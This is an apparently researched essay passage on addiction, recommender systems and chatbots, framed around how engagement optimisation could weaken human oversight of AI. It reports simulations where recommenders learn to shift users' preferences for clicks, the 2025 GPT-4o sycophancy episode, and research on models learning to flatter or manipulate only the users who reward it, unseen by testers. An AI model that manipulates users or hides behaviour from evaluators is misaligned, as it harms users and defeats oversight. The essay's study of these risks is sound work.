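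One reason is that randomness makes it hard to tell when the rewards have stopped. Suppose that each pull of a slot machine has a 1 in 20 chance of winning. The probability of losing 60 pulls in a row is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, so a player who has just done so can't be sure that the machine has stopped paying. If the machine paid on every 20th pull, 20 losses in a row would show that it was broken. The random machine also gives the player no obvious moment to leave, because every pull is equally likely to win.

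Uncertainty about a reward may also increase wanting directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years studying gamblers and the gambling industry in Las Vegas for the book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Heavy players described entering a "machine zone", where time, money and other people faded from their minds. Many said they played to stay in this state, and valued winnings mainly because the money let them keep playing. Designers had made games faster and smoother and added frequent small payouts, some smaller than the bet. Many of the gamblers Schüll met had serious problems, so the book can't show how common such experiences are among casual players. But it does show that a company can lengthen play by removing reasons to pause, without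 making the game more fun.

A video feed resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since the user can't tell which swipe will bring a good video. But fishing also gives unpredictable rewards, and few people fish so much that it ruins their lives. Speed, cost, ease of access and the size of the reward must matter too.

### Gaming disorder and how common it is

The World Health Organization's manual of diseases, the ICD-11, lists gaming disorder as an addictive disorder. A diagnosis requires all three of the following over 12 months, along with serious distress or impairment:

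- impaired control over gaming
- giving gaming increasing priority over other activities
- continuing despite negative consequences

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. The proposed diagnosis requires five of nine criteria, including preoccupation, lying about gaming and using games to relieve a bad mood.

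De Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, gave an ICD-11 and a DSM-5 questionnaire to 2,620 young Swiss men at a military recruitment centre. Of these men, 2.48% had a probable gaming disorder by the ICD-11 criteria and 3.83% by the DSM-5 criteria. Only 30 men met both sets of criteria, fewer than half of those who met the ICD-11's. This suggests that the two questionnaires partly identify different people, and that the ICD-11 doesn't just set a higher bar.

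*Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine meta-analyses. The median estimate of the disorder's prevalence was 6.2%, but some of the meta-analyses included studies that sampled only gamers. In the three that reported the general population separately, the median was 3.1%, with a range from 2.3% to 10%. Rates were more than twice as high in males as in females. A study of 560 people in China and the UK, cited in *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore*, found a prevalence of 1.8% using the ICD-11 criteria.

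Estimated prevalence in the general population is about 3% by questionnaire and perhaps 2% by the ICD-11 criteria. The true figure could well be lower, because even a good questionnaire overestimates a rare condition. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the disorder. A questionnaire that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will flag 288 people, or 2.9% of the population, 198 of whom would not have the disorder.

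### When enthusiasm counts as illness

Researchers disagree more deeply about whether to treat such behaviour as addiction at all. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed the most widely used definition, the components model. As Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, describes it, an addictive activity has six features:

- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour
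- mood modification: it provides a thrill or an escape
- tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't do it
- conflict: it causes trouble with other people, with other activities or within themselves
- relapse: they return to it after trying to cut down

Loss of control is not on the list. Griffiths thinks it often comes with addiction but doesn't have to. He mentions workaholics who plan their work carefully, enjoy it and never try to cut down, even as their marriages fail, and suggests they have lost prudence rather than control. The ICD-11 approach requires impaired control, so it would not count a gamer like this as disordered.

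Joël Billieux and colleagues argued in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (2015) that researchers were treating ordinary enthusiasm as illness. They objected that researchers took the criteria for drug addiction, reworded them for a popular activity, and gave people a questionnaire. Some people always scored highly, so the researchers announced a new addiction. The list of addictions could grow without limit this way, and it already included dancing, tanning and watching television series. Billieux and colleagues wanted researchers to study the psychological processes that keep people doing an activity instead of matching symptoms to a list.

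In *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors* (2017), Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues proposed that a behaviour should not count as an addiction if another disorder explained it better, if the person had willingly chosen an activity that led to harm, if it took a lot of time without causing serious distress or impairment, or if it was a way of coping.

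Griffiths (2019), in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, replied that most of these exclusions would also rule out drug addiction, since alcoholics start drinking willingly and many drink to cope or because they are depressed. He did not object to excluding harmless involvement, and had long held that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". If some questionnaires classify happy enthusiasts as addicted, he argued, their wording is at fault, because his model requires all six features and defines them in terms of harm.

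The reply about alcoholics is a good one, but the problem with questionnaires is serious because most research on the subject uses them. They usually add up the answers, so a high score on one feature can offset a low score on another. For example, two teenagers might rate six statements about social media from 1 to 6. The first gives 6 each for salience and tolerance and 2 for each of the other four. The second gives 2 each for salience and tolerance and 4 for each of the other four. Both score 20, but only the second reports much conflict, withdrawal or failure to cut down.

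Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier, Billieux and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,761 pupils in Spain in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*. Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and mood modification were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Salience and tolerance were associated with less of all three, and with higher self-esteem. The pupils were surveyed only once, so the study can't show what caused what, but it suggests that thinking about an app a great deal is a poor sign of illness.

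The argument about oversight depends only partly on whether a behavior is classed as an addiction, a habit or a strong preference. A happy workaholic and a miserable gambler may both neglect a duty, whatever their diagnosis. The classification still affects the remedy, because treatment will do little for someone who doesn't want to change.

### Rational addiction and present bias

Economists have a similar disagreement. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as people who plan ahead. Using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow and may damage their health. The rational addict foresees both effects and uses it anyway because, to them, the pleasure outweighs the harm. In this model, smokers who expect a tax rise next year will smoke less now, because they don't want a stronger craving when cigarettes cost more.

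On this view, a ban or a time limit only makes the addict worse off. The model explains planned use well, but it is less able to explain why some people pay for help to stop and then fail.

Present bias offers an explanation. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version, which the economist David Laibson popularised in the 1990s, they value a plan at

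$$u_0 + \beta(u_1 + u_2 + \dots)$$

where $u_0$ is the benefit now, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are later benefits, and $\beta$ is less than 1. Suppose that another hour of scrolling tonight brings 6 units of pleasure and costs 8 units of tiredness tomorrow, and that $\beta$ is 0.7. In the morning, both effects lie in the future, so scrolling is worth $0.7 \times (6-8) = -1.4$, and the person plans to go to bed early. At night the pleasure is immediate, so scrolling is worth $6 - 0.7 \times 8 = 0.4$, and they stay up. They have learned nothing new during the day. The change comes only from the time at which they decide.

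A rational addict would never pay for an app that locks their phone, but a present-biased person who recognised their bias might. The *Digital Addiction* experiment, described in the next section, used such limits on phone use to help measure people's self-control problems.

Oversight can be poor under either model. Even someone with perfect self-control may put too little effort into checking an AI system if the errors they miss harm other people. A strong preference for something more entertaining is enough to make such a person check too little, and an app that locks their phone will not help.

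### Signs of addiction among chatbot users

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs of addiction in what chatbot users wrote on Reddit. Neither team surveyed a representative sample of users, so the studies cannot show what share of users is addicted.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use, found by searching 14 forums for terms related to addiction. The largest group had become absorbed in fictional role-play (125), and the next largest in a relationship with an AI companion (86). Only 13 had fallen into endless questions and answers. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that doing anything other than using it made their chest hurt.

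Of these entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience appeared in 55% of them, conflict in 32%, relapse in 23% and withdrawal in 19%. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found that salience, the most common symptom here, is a poor sign of harm, at least for social media. But nobody asked these users about each symptom, so some may have had problems they didn't mention. Twenty-four entries described changes in mental abilities, and some users thought their writing had got worse. These reports bear directly on the third premise, but they are only the users' own impressions.

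Shen and colleagues attribute the attraction of chatbots to what they call the AI Genie, a chatbot's capacity to give users almost exactly what they ask for with very little effort. Slot machines, by contrast, disappoint players most of the time. If Shen and colleagues are right, some people may keep using chatbots because they are reliable, and research on gambling will be an imperfect guide to this behavior.

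In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with AI companions in 248,830 posts from seven forums. They then used the model to check for Griffiths's six features, some under new names, and mood modification was the most common. Disruption to daily life appeared in 25% of the exchanges where the AI acted as a coach, a higher share than for most other roles. Coaching may do harm, but people whose lives are already in disorder may also be more likely to want a coach.

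The model's labels agreed with those of human annotators about 80% of the time, but they cover behaviour that may not be addiction. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was soon blushing and too distracted to work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, though many people react similarly in the first weeks of an ordinary romance. They acknowledge that Reddit may over-represent users with extreme experiences, and that their results are not diagnoses.

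Both studies make it plausible that some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer as a result. To learn how many, researchers would need to question a random sample of users, interview those who report problems, and follow them over time. The follow-up matters because heavy use may not last. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in various activities was often temporary.

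### What a minority can do to oversight

If chatbot addiction is about as common as gaming disorder, it will affect a few people in a hundred. Much stronger products could raise that figure. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. A mass product with a similar addiction rate would be a disaster, even though most of its users would not become addicted. There is no evidence yet that any chatbot comes close to that rate.

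At present rates, milder effects could do more damage than addiction. Suppose two people independently check each AI output, and each normally misses 10% of errors, so together they miss 1%. If 3% of checkers become so addicted that they miss every error, the average checker misses 12.7%, and a pair misses about 1.6%. If nobody is addicted but everyone is a little tired or distracted and misses 15%, a pair misses 2.25%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small common effect can outweigh a severe rare one. Pairs would miss even more if both checkers were tired on the same days.

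So unless addiction became far more common, a society-wide loss of oversight would have to come mainly from ordinary preferences, habits and self-control problems. But even rare addiction could matter a great deal where oversight depends on very few people, such as when only one engineer understands a monitoring system or only one official can order a shutdown.

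## What recommender systems optimise and what this does to users

The second premise is that systems trained on engagement or approval tend to find or generate superstimuli. Recommender systems offer the longest record for testing it. Companies have tuned them on people's behaviour for about twenty years, and researchers have run experiments with thousands of users, in one case millions.

### From millions of items to one

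A large platform may have millions of items it could show when someone opens its app. Examining each one closely would take too long, so a typical system works in three steps.

1. Candidate selection: fast, rough methods cut the stock to perhaps a few hundred items, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked.
2. Prediction: a slower and more accurate model estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions.
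3. Scoring: the system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the highest total first.

In symbols, the score of item $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid i)$$

where $P(a \mid i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on seeing the item, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

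The weights can have unintended effects. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A photo of a friend's baby has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2. A provocative remark about politics has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.34. The system shows the remark first, although the user is less likely to like it.

A company could also give weight to reflective value, meaning how glad the user would later be to have seen the item. The table below rates three videos' reflective value from −5 to +5, and its last two columns add $w$ times that value to the predicted minutes.

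| Video | Predicted minutes | Reflective value | Score if $w=1$ | Score if $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +3 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | −1 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | +2 | 7 | 9 |

Ranking by minutes alone puts B first, the one video the user would regret. A outranks B when $4 + 3w > 9 - w$, or $w > 1.25$. C never comes first, because whenever $w$ is large enough for C to outrank B, A outranks both.

The weight $w$ is the number of minutes of viewing the company will give up to gain the user one point of value. Showing A instead of B loses five minutes and gains four points, so the company shows A only if $w$ is above 1.25. The company also has to know the values, which is harder than counting minutes. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms rarely see what users say they want, because few people answer surveys or press a "Do not recommend" button. If the system wrongly put B's value at +1,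 it would rank A first only if $w$ were above 2.5.

### Why long sessions don't reveal value

A company that watches what its users do instead of surveying them can misjudge what they want, even if its only aim is to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this can happen. It compares the company to a party host who refills an empty crisp bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

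In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self makes the user go on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. While it wants more, it gains $\bar v$ per item on average. For every item, it also gives up $W$, the value of what else the user could be doing.

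The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the user keeps going only as long as item after item hooks the impulsive self, which adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ more items. These bring no benefit and still cost $W$ each. So

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{value to the user} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app if the value would be negative. With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, four feeds compare as follows.

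| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that changes its original feed may see sessions grow from five items to nine. From session length alone, it can't tell whether the value to the user has nearly doubled or mostly disappeared. Return visits add little information, because in this model the user comes back whether a session is worth 9 or 1.

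If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches about 0.83. At that point the user sees ten items and gains nothing, and any further increase makes them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. The model therefore accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete an app, and for the commenter who stayed away from *World of Warcraft*.

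Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since it may also be better. Suppose $\bar v$ rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1. The user is best off when $p$ is about 0.55, but engagement peaks at about 0.90, by which point the value to the user has fallen back to zero. A company that started with a dull feed and kept changing it to increase engagement would help its users for a while and then begin to harm them, but its charts would show engagement rising throughout.

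In the model, the harm is limited because people who foresee their own weakness are, on average, never worse off for using the app. Someone who underestimates their weakness could keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off. Experiments are needed to measure how much real users do this.

### Gaining by changing the user

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. For example, it might strengthen an existing interest or drive away people with unusual tastes.

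A recommender that aims only at the next click normally has no way to learn to change its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that the training method can make this possible. They trained 20 copies of a simple news recommender on simulated readers, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only to predict the next click. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers using the service also shifted faster. A company that runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the version people use most might select for changes in users in a similar way.

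A system that plans over many steps can change users' behaviour more directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run. The system made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

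With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing ones. It did much the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped, but not with the centrist.

Showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user can increase the user's total clicks. The most left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. If those chances stayed the same, thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. Those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system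 that optimised only for the next click would never show the first right-wing article, because the user was more likely to click a left-wing one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to measure how much such a strategy harms users. A system that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, while a short-sighted one scored 5.71. When they scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the system that planned ahead scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The system that planned ahead had shifted users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy, with content they would at first have found worthless.

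When Carroll and colleagues penalised the planner for changing users' tastes, its score as judged by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. A company would have to accept that loss. It would also have to decide which changes to penalise, since a listener who comes to love jazz through a recommendation has not been wronged. The researchers used how tastes would drift under random recommendations as a rough standard.

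In all three studies, the researchers designed simulated users whom a recommender could change in ways that increased engagement. The results show that a learning system can find such a strategy if one exists, but not that one exists for real people and that a real system can find it. Companies including Meta and YouTube have used reinforcement learning in recommenders, but Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. To demonstrate such influence, researchers would need to show that a feed changes its users, that the changed users engage more, and that the system chose its items because of this effect. The experiments with people mainly address whether feeds change users at all.

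### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) offers evidence on how much of their time on social media apps people regret. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over several months in 2020.

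The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps less than the others did, evidently because cutting back had weakened the habit. The difference was 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day for the next three.

The participants had known about the payments three weeks in advance. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier, but the participants' early response was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who plan fully ahead. They forecast quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, so they seem to have understood the habit without acting on that knowledge.

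Another random group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones low enough to restrict their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that they expected trouble controlling their own use.

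Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People who underestimate their future use can end up worse off for using an app, but the error here was small.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the time limits because using an app less today also weakens the desire to use it tomorrow, and this effect builds up over time. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade and affect demand.

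Participants also varied widely around this average. According to a later account by the same team, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The group that received payments reported slightly better wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people typically differ). Better concentration and less distraction accounted for most of this gain. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

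The participants volunteered, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, so adding such a feature to every phone would probably have a smaller effect. But the experiment predates much of the growth of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching. The 31% also doesn't measure the effect of recommender systems, because it includes web browsers and because people can waste an evening on messages from friends even when no ranking model is involved.

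### Ranked feeds against other feeds

Researchers isolate the effect of ranking by comparing it with a simpler order on the same platform. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

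The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). They made readers feel angrier but also happier. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend longer on the site. So ranking increased use while, at least for political tweets, giving people more of what they said they didn't want, much as the moreish feed does in the model.

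Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by how much each person wanted to see them. The selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Measuring reflective value by asking people therefore has biases too.

These were reactions to single tweets. To look for lasting effects, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other side did not detectably change over a period of up to three months.

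Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching the ranking off was the wrong way to test its effects, because it might already have influenced users. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, about 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one.

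Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD on a combined measure. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on attitudes. Their engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be chance. Neither switch affected wellbeing.

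A likely reason for the difference is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they would still see these accounts' posts in a chronological feed. In reconstructed chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality from those who accept the default, and may react differently to the same posts.

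This is good evidence that a real feed can change its users in ways that outlast the feed, but it is not evidence of the strategy in the simulations. X's ranking may have changed people simply by showing them popular posts, without increasing their later engagement or having learned to do so.

### A better recommender at Netflix

If optimisation tends towards superstimuli, improving a recommender should make its product noticeably harder to leave. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report an experiment there that measured the size of this effect. From February to April 2025, the company froze the recommendation system for a random group of subscribers and gave another group every improvement its engineers released. The experiment covered 8.5 million people over 60 days.

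Netflix trains its recommender on signals such as plays, viewing time and thumbs up or down, which it uses as proxies for whether people will keep subscribing. One algorithm chooses and orders the rows on the homepage, and others order the titles within each row. Netflix has improved the recommender with new model designs, better training data and changes to how much weight different user actions get.

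The group with the improvements watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 seconds. Even if the engineers achieved the same gain every two months, viewing would grow by only about 2% a year.

The extra viewing doesn't look like compulsion either. People watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs up. On average, titles matched viewers' tastes about as well as before, or very slightly worse. Aridor and colleagues think people who found more to watch also watched some titles they liked a little less. Recommendations also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, which suggests the system had become better at recognising individual tastes.

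Netflix had been refining its recommender for two decades, so it may have already made the easy gains. It also charges a subscription and offers mostly films and series that take months or years to make. An app funded by advertising, with a steady supply of new thirty-second clips, has different incentives and faster feedback, and might gain more from each improvement.

### The case that recommenders serve users

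Without a recommender, people would have to spend a long time searching through millions of videos. On this view, people use ranked feeds more because the feeds are better, and the growth in use is no more worrying than the success of a well-run bookshop.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Netflix's users finished and liked more titles. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, most people felt that their smartphone made their life better, 19% felt that it made their life worse, and about 42% did not want to change how long they used it.

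Economists also estimate the benefit in money, as consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. One method is to ask how much someone would have to be paid to give the product up. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for single platforms in the United States. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users combined, so even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than twice the loss.

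The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people with a strong habit demand more money to give a product up, which makes it appear more valuable. Other people's use has a similar effect. A student might want $40 to quit an app while all her friends stay, because she would miss their plans, but be willing to pay $10 for everyone to quit together. A survey of how much people would have to be paid to quit on their own would record a $40 benefit from a product she wishes did not exist. If many users feel as she does, each has a good reason to stay even though all of them would be better off without the app. Allcott and colleagues warn that their figures leave out such effects between users, which could increase the total overuse caused by self-control problems.

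Still, the defenders are right about the typical user. A product can take up more of people's time than they would like and still be well worth having. The defenders' case is much weaker for the 13% who lose over 100 minutes a day, since a large average benefit doesn't help them.

### Ranking, content and the missing place to stop

Critics of "the algorithm" often mean the whole product, which has at least three parts that could keep people watching: the ranking, the content and the interface. The ranking determines the order of items, while the content has its own appeal in any order. In the interface, infinite scroll loads more items whenever the user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Both features remove moments when someone might decide to stop.

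The comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds come closest to measuring the effect of ranking alone, because people scroll through both kinds in the same app. But X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so part of its effect comes from the larger pool of posts. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed.

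Content matters a good deal even without ranking. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they were looking for them. This counts against the common belief, mentioned by Milli and colleagues, that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. In the long run, though, ranking and content are hard to separate, because ranking affects what people post. If angry posts do well, people who want an audience learn to write them, and the chronological feed fills with them too. An experiment that changes the feed for only a few thousand people on a platform can't detect this.

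None of these experiments varied autoplay or infinite scroll on its own. The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' time limits, which gave people a stopping point and cut use by 16% without changing ranking or content. This suggests stopping points matter, but people set their own limits, and a hard block is a stronger intervention than a pause between videos.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the effect of autoplay depends on what plays next. Autoplay is like a host who automatically refills guests' bowls, which does little harm with salad but a lot with crisps. To measure the effects of ranking and autoplay separately, a company could randomly give users a ranked or chronological feed, with or without autoplay. If ranking alone added 5 minutes of use a day, autoplay alone added 5, and the two together added 20, half of the increase would come from the combination, and removing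 either one would cut 15 of the 20 minutes.

### Are today's feeds superstimuli?

The experiments described here compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, a new recommender with an older one, and people who had time limits with people who did not. None compared a feed with the natural stimuli for the same response, a comparison that the definition of a superstimulus requires.

Ranked tweets angered readers more than other tweets did, by 0.27 SD. But anger presumably evolved for conflicts with people nearby, and even an unusually annoying tweet can anger someone far less than a face-to-face insult from a neighbour.

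Curiosity about what other people are doing is the best candidate for a response that feeds trigger more strongly than ordinary life does. People around the world spend more than two hours a day on social media, and few of them would find two hours of fresh gossip in a village every day. But time spent depends on supply as well as on the strength of the response. Guests will eat crisps for longer from a bowl that never empties, even if the crisps are the same. To find out whether a feed is more compelling than good company, researchers could offer people an hour of either, equally easy to get and to leave, and see which they choose and how long they stay.

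Until someone does this, there is no good reason to call today's feeds superstimuli. They may contain some, such as a photograph of an impossibly beautiful face, but the recommender did not make them. The second premise therefore holds for recommenders only in a weaker form. Systems trained on engagement do find things that people use more, and some of that extra use goes against what people say they want. The measured gains from ranking are modest, and a feed that takes 48 unwanted minutes a day from the average user could do so just by being good enough, always available and endless.

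## Chatbots, AI companions and generated video

When a recommender has nothing that suits a viewer at a given moment, it can only show the closest match, but a chatbot or video generator can make something that suits them. If systems trained on engagement or approval ever produce true superstimuli, chatbots and video generators are the most likely to do so.

### What generation adds

A film has to please a large audience to earn back its cost, so its makers avoid jokes that only a few people would get. A chatbot's reply costs next to nothing to make and has to please only one person. The chatbot can also adjust what it says during the conversation, while a feed can only move on to another finished video. If a user ignores a joke and writes two paragraphs about her sister, the chatbot can drop the jokes and ask about her sister.

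Being able to make many variations easily helps because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose the appeal of video clips on some theme follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 clips is 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical clip, the best of 100 is 2.5 more, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 more. Each tenfold increase in the number of clips adds less than the one before.

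The gain also depends on how well the system can predict which clip is best. If its predictions contain as much random error as real information, the clip it picks from 1,000 will be only about 2.3 SD better than average. To improve its predictions, the system needs viewers' reactions, and a person who watches 300 clips a day supplies only 300 reactions a day, however many clips the generator could make.

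Chatbots get richer feedback than a log of watch times, because users explain themselves in words. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Of these users, 237 also donated their chat histories. In 80% of the donated sessions, they sought emotional or social support, for instance by discussing personal problems or their health. These histories therefore record what users worry about. Whether this makes the chatbot harder to stop using depends on what the company trains it to do.

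### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, developers score the model's answers on several weighted signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and likeable. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

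Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 5 and has a 90% chance. If the total score is the quality plus $w$ times the chance of a thumbs-up, the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 10. Two changes to the training might each have the same effect as adding 6 to $w$. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead, but together they would favor the flattering one. OpenAI thinks something similar happened. Several changes that had looked good separately may together have weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

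OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks also relied on approval. The few users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In its first statement about the episode, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025).

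This is good evidence that training on approval can push a model towards flattery without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about superstimuli, because people can like a flattering answer and still be able to stop asking for more, and OpenAI's account gives no figures on whether people used ChatGPT for longer. The flattery was also blatant, which helps explain why the company reversed it so quickly.

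A subtler version might last. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already raised the possibility that training on user feedback leads a model to manipulate particular users. Suppose that 98 users in 100 dislike flattery and 2 love it. A model that flattered everyone would lose approval overall, but one that could recognise those 2 users from how they write would gain approval by flattering only them. Testers who write like the other 98 would never see the flattery.

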